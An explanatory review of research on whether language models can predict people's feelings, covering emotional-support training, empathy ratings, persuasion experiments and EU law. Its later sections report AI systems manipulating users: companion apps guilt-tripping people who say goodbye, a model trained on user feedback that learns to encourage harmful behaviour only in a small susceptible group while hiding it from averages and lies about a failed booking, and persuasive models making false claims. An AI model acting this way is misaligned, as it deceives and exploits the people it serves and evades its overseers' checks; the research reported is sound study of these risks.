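The sum runs over the turns, and each *w* is a weight. Reliability measures whether the reply fits the facts, and reasoning measures whether the chain of inferences makes sense. The overthinking penalty discourages long reasoning about simple questions. The prediction score depends on whether the predicted reaction is plausible and fits the strategy, so it does not directly reward replies for making users happier. The emotional gain does, because it is the user's predicted emotional state at the end of the conversation minus their state at the start.

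After training, the model replies without predicting the user's reaction. In test conversations about everyday emotional problems, it reached a satisfactory resolution 92.1% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the original Qwen model. A version trained without the prediction rewards reached one 87.2% of the time, so the predictions seem to have contributed to the improvement.

But language models played the users in these tests and also judged how the users felt. In a small blinded comparison of 100 scenarios, EmoLLM's conversations ranked above the original model's, but those users were simulated too. The results therefore do not show that EmoLLM makes real people feel better.

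### When the predictor's errors become the target

If the simulated user responds to reassurance more warmly than real people do, training will make EmoLLM too reassuring, and this would look like an improvement in tests with a similar simulated user. There is some reason to expect such errors, because EmoLLM relies on its own appraisals, and most models in *CAREBench* predicted feelings less accurately when they used their own.

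Even random errors make the highest-scoring reply look better than it is. Suppose four replies would help someone equally, but the predicted benefit of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The reply with the highest score will look about 0.5 points better than it is, because it has the most favourable error. Over many conversations, random errors favour different replies and largely cancel out, but training reinforces consistent errors because they favour the same kind of reply every time.

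Zhang and colleagues also had the model predict several steps ahead. They proved that ignoring everything after step *n* can distort the estimated value of a reply by at most

γⁿ × *R*max / (1 − γ)

Here *R*max is the largest possible reward per step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The limit shrinks as *n* grows, but it covers only the error from stopping early, not mistakes in the predicted steps, which build on one another. In practice, looking three steps ahead worked better than looking one step ahead, and the gains diminished after that. Training on real users' reactions would remove the simulated user's errors, but it could also teach a model to exploit those reactions.

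### Helping someone see a situation differently

Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one interprets a situation to change how one feels about it. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people going through breakups. Andy thinks his was his fault and feels guilty, while Betty blames her partner and feels angry. Reminding Andy that a relationship takes effort from both people might help him, but it could annoy Betty.

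To help with reappraisal, a model must identify the appraisal behind a feeling and judge whether the person has good reason for it. Recognising that Andy is unhappy isn't enough. This is hard because models have had particular trouble with appraisals of responsibility and control, which are often the ones that need to change.

Zhan and colleagues had psychologists write guidelines for responding to six appraisals, including self-blame and lack of control. Language models then replied to Reddit posts by people seeking support with anxiety, anger, parenting or the Covid-19 pandemic. Four psychologists with clinical expertise rated a sample of the replies. The table compares human replies with GPT-4 Turbo's. The last three rows show replies that the model revised for one appraisal at a time.

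| Reply | Fit with the guidelines (1 to 10) | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular Reddit comment | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Written by a psychology PhD student | 5.79 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple request for a reappraisal | 3.88 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, identifying appraisals first | 5.06 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the guidelines | 7.81 | 3.88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with both | 8.31 | 4.25 |

The guidelines improved the fit much more than identifying the person's appraisals did. With Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, adding the appraisal step to the guidelines lowered the score from 7.43 to 5.71. So advice on how to respond seems to have helped the models more than explicitly working out how the person saw the situation. The scores for fit overstate the models' advantage over Reddit users, who had never seen the guidelines. But the psychologists also rated the Reddit comments as harmful 39%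 of the time, and the models' replies about 2% of the time.

The people who wrote the posts did not rate the replies. *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (2023) lists three requirements for a successful new interpretation: the person must be able to relate to it, use it to overcome the negative thought, and remember it the next time a similar thought occurs. A psychologist reading a stranger's post can only guess whether a reply meets these requirements.

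Later studies tested reappraisal on people's own problems. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2026), 100 employees of a large US technology company discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot asked 11 questions, starting with what had happened and ending with how they might see it as a challenge or an opportunity. Their stress fell by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so some of the drop might have occurred if they had only written about the problem.

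The chatbot had instructions not to suggest interpretations. It acknowledged what people wrote, asked for missing details and left them to reappraise their situation. A chatbot that works this way has much less need to predict feelings, because the people doing the reappraisal know the situation best.

In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025), participants reported understanding and controlling their emotions better after repeated sessions with a social robot in university halls and departments. Even when people improve, the cause can be unclear. *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* notes that an AI reply often mixes sympathy, advice, reappraisal and questions, any of which might have helped.

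### Why do people rate AI empathy so highly?

Much of the evidence that models are good at emotional support comes from ratings of single messages. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short descriptions of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten ordinary people in two experiments, and from trained crisis helpline volunteers in the other two. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, even when they knew which replies were GPT-4's.

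The raters had not lived through the experiences. GPT-4 tends to guess a writer's feelings much as other readers do, so a rater may find its reply perceptive because it matches the rater's own guess. A writer who felt calm when a pipe flooded her flat would be less impressed by a reply about how frightening it must have been.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the people seeking support rated the replies themselves. AI replies generally made them feel more heard than human replies did, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. They rated AI and human replies about equally when the replies were accurately labeled.

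Health care shows a similar pattern. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared the empathy of chatbots and professionals. Thirteen favoured the chatbots, and the other two, both on skin conditions, favoured the doctors. Across the 13 studies with usable data, chatbots scored an average of 0.87 standard deviations higher, or about two points on a ten-point scale. These 13 studies all used older ChatGPT models.

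The raters in these studies judged only written text, and were usually clinicians, students or people standing in for the patients. Only one study used an established empathy questionnaire. Length may also have helped the chatbots. In one study, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher for empathy than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not score significantly higher. In another, patients with lupus rated ChatGPT's English answers 1.32 points higher than rheumatologists' answers on an 11-point scale, while rheumatologists rated the two sets of answers almost equally.

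People may not choose empathy from an AI even when they rate it more highly than empathy from a person. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe experiments in which people chose between the two. Participants said the AI's messages were better and made them feel more heard, but they tended to choose the person. Frequent users of AI were no more likely to choose the AI.

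One possible explanation is that empathy takes effort, so a person who offers it shows that the recipient matters to them. The ratings only partly support this. Greater perceived effort went with greater perceived empathy, especially for messages from people. But participants thought the AI had put more effort into its messages than people had, although it is unclear what they meant by effort when they rated a machine.

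Cameron suggests that someone might accept clumsier empathy from a close friend because the friend knows them and has chosen to be there. Predicting feelings accurately doesn't give a model that relationship. But the experiments gave people a choice they often lack in real life, and Wenger thinks AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available. Dechant (2025) makes a similar case for Future Me, a student chatbot that could offer immediate guidance and help students reach human support when they need it.

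### Does the benefit last?

A message can comfort someone without leaving them better off a month later. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for 28 days. They report that very heavy users tended to show more signs of emotional dependence on it. The effects of voice conversations varied with how people had felt at the start and how much they used the chatbot.

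The researchers assigned people at random to different versions of ChatGPT, but the participants decided how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people more dependent, or people prone to dependence may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether they would have been better off without it.

A newer trial, *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning In Life* (Schoene, Lyubomirsky and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral comparison. It tested four chatbots with 2,936 people. Each led users through an exercise, such as expressing gratitude to a particular person or reflecting on what gives their life meaning. All four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety. The researchers were due to present these results at a conference that lists their talk as withdrawn. Stanford University still describes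 the findings on its website, calling the gains short-term and warning that they do not extend to all emotional support from AI.

These improvements show little about the value of predicting feelings, because a gratitude exercise can help someone even if the chatbot can't predict their reaction. A better test would be to give real users versions of the same chatbot that differ only in how accurately they predict users' reactions, and follow the users for several months, which none of these trials did.

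The available trials also cover a narrow range of people. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of 45 tools that use language models to help people track, understand or manage their feelings. The participants were mostly young people at universities. If models judge everyone's feelings too uniformly, a tool that works for these users may fail people whose reactions are less typical.

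### Would a forecast help someone decide?

A person choosing between two jobs needs to know which one they would be happier in, so errors that affect the forecasts for both jobs equally cancel out, as they do when a chatbot chooses between replies. But the forecasts must apply to that person and cover months or years, which is much harder than predicting the effect of a message.

Suppose the true difference in happiness between the jobs is *d* points, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the forecasts put the better job first is

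*P* = Φ(*d* / (σ√2))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and one job would make the person three points happier, the forecasts will rank it higher 92% of the time. If the true difference is only half a point, that falls to 59%, not much better than a coin toss. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the close decisions that people are most likely to want help with, though choosing wrongly in these cases also makes less difference to their happiness.

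No published trial appears to have given people a language model's forecast of their feelings, let them use it to make a decision, and then checked whether they were happier with the result. *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) is the closest test, but it used a much older kind of system. Its app, EmotiCal, used people's past moods and activities to forecast their future moods and suggest activities that might improve them. EmotiCal users recorded better moods and greater emotional self-awareness than people who only tracked their moods. But the two groups did not differ on a standard mood questionnaire, and the suggestions might have worked just as well without the forecasts.

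EmotiCal also shows that a forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. For example, the app might predict a gloomy Thursday, prompting the user to go for a run and feel fine. Therapists might use forecasts in the same way. Northeastern University (2026) describes machine-learning models that predict how sad, anxious, cheerful or contented a person will be, which could help care providers offer support before someone gets worse. If that support worked, the forecast would look inaccurate afterwards.

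Another approach lets people talk to a simulation of their future selves. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were choosing between two options, such as law school and medical school. Some thought about the decision on their own. Others talked to one or more animated images of themselves, aged by 30 years and speaking in a copy of their voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each image's "memories" of a life that followed one of the options.

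Of the people who met a future self for each option, 34% switched from one option to the other, compared with 11% of those who thought alone. In another group, people also met a future self who had taken a third path suggested by the AI, and eight of the 40 chose that path. Only one of the 37 people who thought alone chose something outside their original two options, but nobody had suggested a third option to them.

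The study shows that these conversations can change decisions, but not that they improve them. The future selves described only good outcomes, and nobody checked how people later felt about their choices. Talking to a future self did not reduce people's uncertainty and conflict over the decision significantly more than thinking alone did. In Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?*, the decision scientist Simon van Baal says he would have liked a comparison with talking to another person, which is what people usually do.

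### When a correct prediction is a bad guide

Suppose a woman is nervous about phoning her landlord and asks a chatbot whether she can wait until next week. The chatbot may correctly predict that saying yes will relieve her. But the call may be harder next week, and the problem may have grown. EmoLLM's emotional gain would not capture these later effects, because it covers only the change between the start and end of a conversation. The reliability score would penalise a false reassurance, but not necessarily a true one that helped her put off the call. The chatbot could instead ask whether she wants comfort or help preparing for the call.

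Some unpleasant feelings are worth having. If Andy's relationship ended because he lied to his partner, a reply that persuaded him he was not to blame might make him feel better but remove his reason to apologise. Someone who learns to see an impossible workload as a challenge may feel less stressed and stay in a job they should leave. A model could correctly predict relief in these cases and still give bad advice, so it also has to assess whether the person's original appraisal was true.

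Forecasts of recovery raise a similar problem. People often get over a breakup sooner than they expect, but this is not a reason to end a good relationship. A correct forecast also does not always comfort people. A man whose wife left him yesterday may not want to hear that he will feel much better by March.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, also interviewed by Science News, argues that more information cannot settle the hardest choices. In her view, neither option is better overall, though they lead to very different lives. Someone might care for an ageing parent instead of pursuing a career, knowing that the career would make them happier. Chang is developing a chatbot that spends hours taking people through such decisions, including how each option might turn out well or badly. It asks whether they can commit to one option, and those who cannot may decide to wait.

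## Does it make persuasion and manipulation easier?

A chatbot that can predict which reply will comfort someone could use the same skill to get them to buy something, change their vote or keep talking. The worry is that it would choose whatever message sways a person, whether or not it's good for them. Advertisers have an interest in such predictions, and MediaPost's *AI Tool Uses Human Emotion To Predict Ad Outcomes* (2026) describes a product that predicts how an ad will match people's emotions.

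The worry is justified only if feelings influence people's decisions and the system can predict the effect of each message well enough to choose messages better than it otherwise would. Someone also has to instruct or train it, perhaps by accident, to pursue a goal other than the user's.

People decide partly by forecasting their own feelings, so a system can persuade them by influencing that forecast, without knowing how they will really feel. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a strategy that prompts a model to suggest that people who reject its view will feel regret, anxiety or exclusion, and that people who accept it will feel proud and safe. People tend to overestimate how long regret lasts, so the threat of it can work even if the regret would be gone in a week. A model that shares people's mistaken forecasts could therefore still be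 good at manipulating them, even though it would be a poor adviser.

### When is an appeal to feelings manipulative?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion has open goals and offers facts and reasons the person can examine and reject. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

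By this definition, a message can appeal to feelings without being manipulative. If it is true that a patient will probably regret skipping a cancer test, a doctor who tells him so is giving him a reason to take it. A phone shop assistant manipulates customers by saying they would be devastated by a cracked screen if they had no insurance, while knowing that customers get over one in a day or two.

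Akbulut and colleagues at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, also distinguish the harm of being manipulated from any harm that follows. If a dentist's chatbot uses an invented statistic to frighten someone into seeing the dentist, the person may be better off, but the chatbot has still bypassed their judgement.

In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro changed participants' beliefs and behaviour on policy, finance and health. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so counting the emotional appeals in a transcript is a poor way to estimate their influence.

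### Does reading someone's feelings help a chatbot choose its words?

The most direct evidence is a small experiment in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the headset sent the model the person's heart rate and pupil size. The model was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after two conversations.

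In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 without them. Across the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with signals and 26% of those without. In the conversations where participants knew about the sensing, the gap in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. Those conversations always came last, so the order may also have affected the ratings.

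These differences are large, but they may have little to do with reading feelings correctly. When Wei and colleagues removed the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. With both in place, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more assertions, which might be more persuasive regardless of what the signals showed. Wei and colleagues did not check whether the model had inferred the right emotions.

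In a preliminary test, judges almost always noticed emotional adaptation when the model had both signals and instructions, but only 15% of the time when it had instructions alone. The signals clearly changed the model's replies, but somebody else's heart rate might have changed them just as much. Comparing real signals with false ones would show whether the signals' accuracy matters.

Other experiments show that chatbots can steer people, but don't isolate the role of emotion prediction. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with the help of an AI agent. Those whose agent had a hidden incentive shifted towards harmful options more than those with a neutral agent.

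### Predicting the effect and skipping the feeling

A persuader can also predict directly whether a message will change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this as part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers measured the effect by comparing them with people who had no such conversation.

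In some conversations, the model drafted at least 12 replies for each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, then picked the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most. The table compares this method with two others.

| What the researchers added | Effect without it (points) | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to provide facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
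| Choosing replies by predicted opinion change, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted opinion change, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Information about the individual | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Choosing among drafts can only help if the drafts differ. Suppose their true effects have a standard deviation of σ, and the predictor's scores correlate with those effects at *r*. If both follow a bell curve, picking the highest-scoring of *k* drafts improves the effect by an average of

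gain = *r* × σ × *E*ₖ

*E*ₖ is the expected value of the highest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.6 for 12 draws and 1.9 for 20. With *r* at .5 and σ at one point, choosing the best of 12 drafts gains about 0.8 of a point. Halving the variety of the drafts halves the gain. This fits the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues suggest for the commercial models, that the drafts may have been too similar to leave much choice.

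The formula also shows why predicting feelings may be an inefficient way to change someone's opinion. Suppose a predictor's scores correlate at .5 with how each draft makes people feel, and those feelings correlate at .4 with how far their opinions move. If the scores carry no other information about opinions, *r* is only .5 × .4 = .2, and the gain falls from 0.8 to about 0.3. Emotion prediction would help more where the decision depends almost entirely on feelings, as it may when someone is lonely or frightened.

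In politics, information mattered more. Of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues put in the prompts, asking for facts and evidence worked best. Two strategies from psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing (which relies on sympathetic listening), did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points.

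Many of those claims were false. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. Still, a company that knowingly deployed such a system would be misrepresenting the facts to its users, and it would not need to predict their emotions to do so.

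### How much does tailoring to the individual add?

The table's information about individuals included their starting opinions, their explanations of those opinions and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using this information added 0.43 points, or about 5%, to an effect of 8.5 points. No method of personalisation added more than one point.

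*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much bigger advantage. In the study, 900 people debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The table compares the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's view with the odds in debates against a person who didn't have this information.

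| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without it | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Person with personal information | −16% | −42% to +23% |

Judging by the first two rows, the six facts raised GPT-4's odds by about half. The difference was only just statistically significant (*P* = .04), so the true benefit could be far smaller. It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts, because the measured style of its arguments was much the same with and without them. Hackenburg and colleagues had over 80 times as many participants, so their estimate is a better guide to the average benefit in political conversations.

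A small average effect could still include a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by an extra 21 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only about 0.4. Neither study shows that this happened, but someone looking for a few susceptible people, such as a fraudster, would care more about the 2% than the average.

The two studies also gave the model no record of how the person had reacted in the past. Such a record helped Hu and Collier's Gemini model predict a reader's reactions, and companion apps and other chatbots with a memory may eventually hold long ones. Personalisation can also affect what people reveal. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days, and those with personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information.

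Models do not seem to tailor their persuasion much when nobody has asked them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examined the persuasion techniques models use unprompted in everyday conversations and found that these depended mostly on the topic and the model, and little on which of 15 kinds of response the user gave. Someone seeking mental health support would get considerably more emotional validation from Alibaba's Qwen3 than from Claude Sonnet 4, whatever that person's conversational style.

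### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to discuss the topic, but users of an ordinary chatbot may never bring it up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. With some voters, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Others used an unmodified version, and some of these had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

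Eight weeks of covert persuasion by the chatbot moved users' opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert effect was smaller partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up the topic. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with these users, and 40% of the users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on users who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so passing remarks were also much less persuasive than a full discussion.

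Users in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but more users would notice.

The chatbot chose when to raise basic income based on the topic of conversation rather than the user's mood. Raising it just after someone said they were afraid of losing their job might have been more persuasive, but nobody has tested this. Hackenburg, Salvi, Velez and their colleagues did not measure how well their models predicted participants' feelings. The claim that better emotion prediction would make chatbots more persuasive is therefore mostly an inference.

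### How companion apps respond to goodbye

A companion app does not have to steer the conversation towards feelings. It also has a chance to persuade users to stay when they say goodbye, and most such apps earn more the longer people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations in the three collections it examined.

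De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then left, 200 times per app. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to the farewell in 374 of their combined 1,000 conversations, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed they would suffer or acted as if the user needed permission to go. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, never did this. The audit cannot show whether the companies intended these replies or whether the models had learned them from romantic fiction and role-play.

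To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a differently worded neutral one, and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

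| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

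Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send extra messages after all five replies, often to tell the companion off. Many people stayed out of politeness. Enjoyment was not why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the user had repeated that they were leaving.

The hint kept people in the conversation longest. This is less impressive than it looks, because someone who hears that there is one more thing to say will naturally ask what it is. But the hint was also the only one of the five replies that did not significantly raise any measure of backlash, so a company that wanted longer conversations without complaints would choose this form of manipulation.

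None of this required predictions about individual users. Every user in a group received the same sentence, and in another experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A model that could predict reactions might let a company skip such experiments, or identify which users would respond to pleading instead of curiosity.

### What a model learns from a thumbs-up

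A chatbot can also learn to exploit feelings without anyone asking it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the model and rated its replies. Training then made well-rated kinds of reply more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model was used in the next round.

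In one setting, users told the model about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. When only 2% of users gave this kind of feedback, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged only them and kept giving everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would hide the harmful behaviour.

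Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce manipulation, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in one where the chatbot could not complete a booking, it stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative models and the original.

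The users were other language models, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are or how often commercial chatbots learn this way. The model only had to learn which cues went with approval, so it never had to name an emotion. EmoLLM's developers rewarded their system for improving a simulated user's mood, which creates a similar incentive if some users feel better when the model encourages something that harms them.

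### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has separate bans on manipulation and emotion recognition. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only when the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

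The first ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, even if that isn't their objective. It could therefore apply to a model that learned from user feedback to manipulate people, though a court would still have to decide whether a technique that nobody chose was "purposefully manipulative".

The emotion recognition ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which is personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban's wording does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets the ban in its 2025 guidelines as covering only systems that infer emotions from such data.

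On that reading, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from the content of a text alone. An employer could not use a chatbot like the one in the headset study to infer employees' emotions from their heart rate and pupils. Under the guidelines, the way someone types also counts as biometric. But the ban would not stop an employer from giving staff emails to a language model and asking which employees are unhappy, although data protection law might.

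The ban also does not cover companion apps or advertising, so their users rely mainly on the rules about manipulation. Keeping someone talking for an extra minute and a half is unlikely to count as significant harm. But the Act also recognises harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that the tactic harms lonely users who encounter it every night. It would need evidence of the effects on them over months, which the farewell experiments do not provide.

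## How should this skill be tested?

The best-known evidence that language models understand feelings comes from emotional intelligence tests. Schlegel and colleagues found that models averaged 81% on five such tests, while people averaged 56%. These tests differ in their questions and in how their designers chose the correct answers.

| Test | What it asks | Basis for the correct answer | Models | People |
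|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Which emotion an event would cause, or which event caused an emotion | Appraisal theory | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (blends) | Which two emotions the person in a story feels | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and earlier data | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | What someone in an upsetting situation should do | Expert opinion | 78% | 52% |
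| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (regulation) | What you would think in an upsetting situation at work | Research on healthy and unhealthy ways of coping | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test (management) | What you would do about another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 75% | 45% |

Only the first two tests ask what someone feels. The other three are about coping with emotions, and their questions often name the emotion. One question describes a crying colleague who has lost his job as "very sad and desperate" and asks what you would do if you had a meeting in ten minutes. The models outscored people by 18 percentage points on each of the first two tests and by 26 to 30 points on the other three, so their lead was smallest on the tests closest to predicting feelings.

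The test of emotional blends also gives clues that a forecaster would not have. In one story, Rachel's heart beats faster at a concert and she wishes the moment could last forever, reactions that nobody could observe beforehand. The first test is therefore the only one that resembles a forecast. In one of its questions, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Under appraisal theory, the answer is relief, because something unpleasant has ended. If Alfonso wanted the supervisor's job, he might mainly feel hope, but a test taker who chose "hope" would lose the point.

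The human average also depends on who took the tests. The 56% comes mostly from students. Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests, two of them shortened, to 467 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, who averaged 62%.

### Who decides what the right answer is?

The most widely used method is to count the most common answer as correct, according to *QEPro*, a paper about a test for French managers. Other tests rely on experts. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) explain that the first version of their test gave, for example, 0.81 points for an answer that 81% of the experts had chosen. For the new version, eight psychologists consulted summaries of the research, discussed their disagreements and discarded questions that had no clear answer.

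Even experts may need to know what someone wants before they can say which response is best. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* gives the example of an employee whose supervisor criticises her work. Hiding her anger may be wise if she wants to stay on good terms with the supervisor, but less so if she wants to protect her self-esteem.

Mayer and colleagues mention another method, target scoring, in which test takers estimate a real person's emotional responses. Researchers abandoned it because it suits only some questions and because some of the people being judged respond in unusual ways. That makes sense for a test of general knowledge about emotions. But a model that predicts feelings will have users who respond in unusual ways, and a test that leaves such people out can't show how well the model handles them. A score of 81% therefore measures agreement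 with experts or theories about fictional people, not accuracy about any real person's feelings.

An earlier result has the same limitation. Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, gave ChatGPT 20 scenarios from the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. It scored 85 out of 100 in January 2023 and 98 a month later, while French men had averaged 56 and French women 59. The scale measures how complex a description of feelings is. Naming a physical sensation earns few points, and describing two people's different mixtures of emotions earns the most. In a scenario where a boss praises someone's work, ChatGPT answered that the person would feel proud, validated, relieved and more motivated. A person who wrote only "relieved" would score lower, even if that was all they would feel.

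### What else can distort a score?

Using onlookers' ratings as the standard can inflate scores for speech as well as for text. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used recordings of 273 monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings after each one. It measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. A speech model trained on onlookers' ratings of podcasts scored .48 against onlookers' ratings of how activated the speakers were, but only .03 against the speakers' own ratings. On valence, or how positive or negative the speakers felt, the best model scored .34 against the speakers' ratings. Human onlookers did about as well on valence (.35) and no better on activation (−.18).

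El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model, judge how much each monologue mattered to the speaker. The model's estimates of valence agreed with the speakers' at .80 for the monologues it judged most significant, but hardly at all for those it judged least significant. A test made up of dramatic stories could therefore greatly overstate how well a model judges people's feelings on an ordinary day.

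Overall scores can hide a model's failures on particular emotions. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked models which emotion viewers had rated highest for each of 504 pictures. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 84 out of 100 overall, but 0 for anger and about 10 for surprise. These low scores barely affected the total because viewers rated anger highest for only seven pictures and surprise for 19, compared with 268 for happiness. Averaging across viewers also hides errors about people who react unusually, such as someone who finds a picture of a spider charming.

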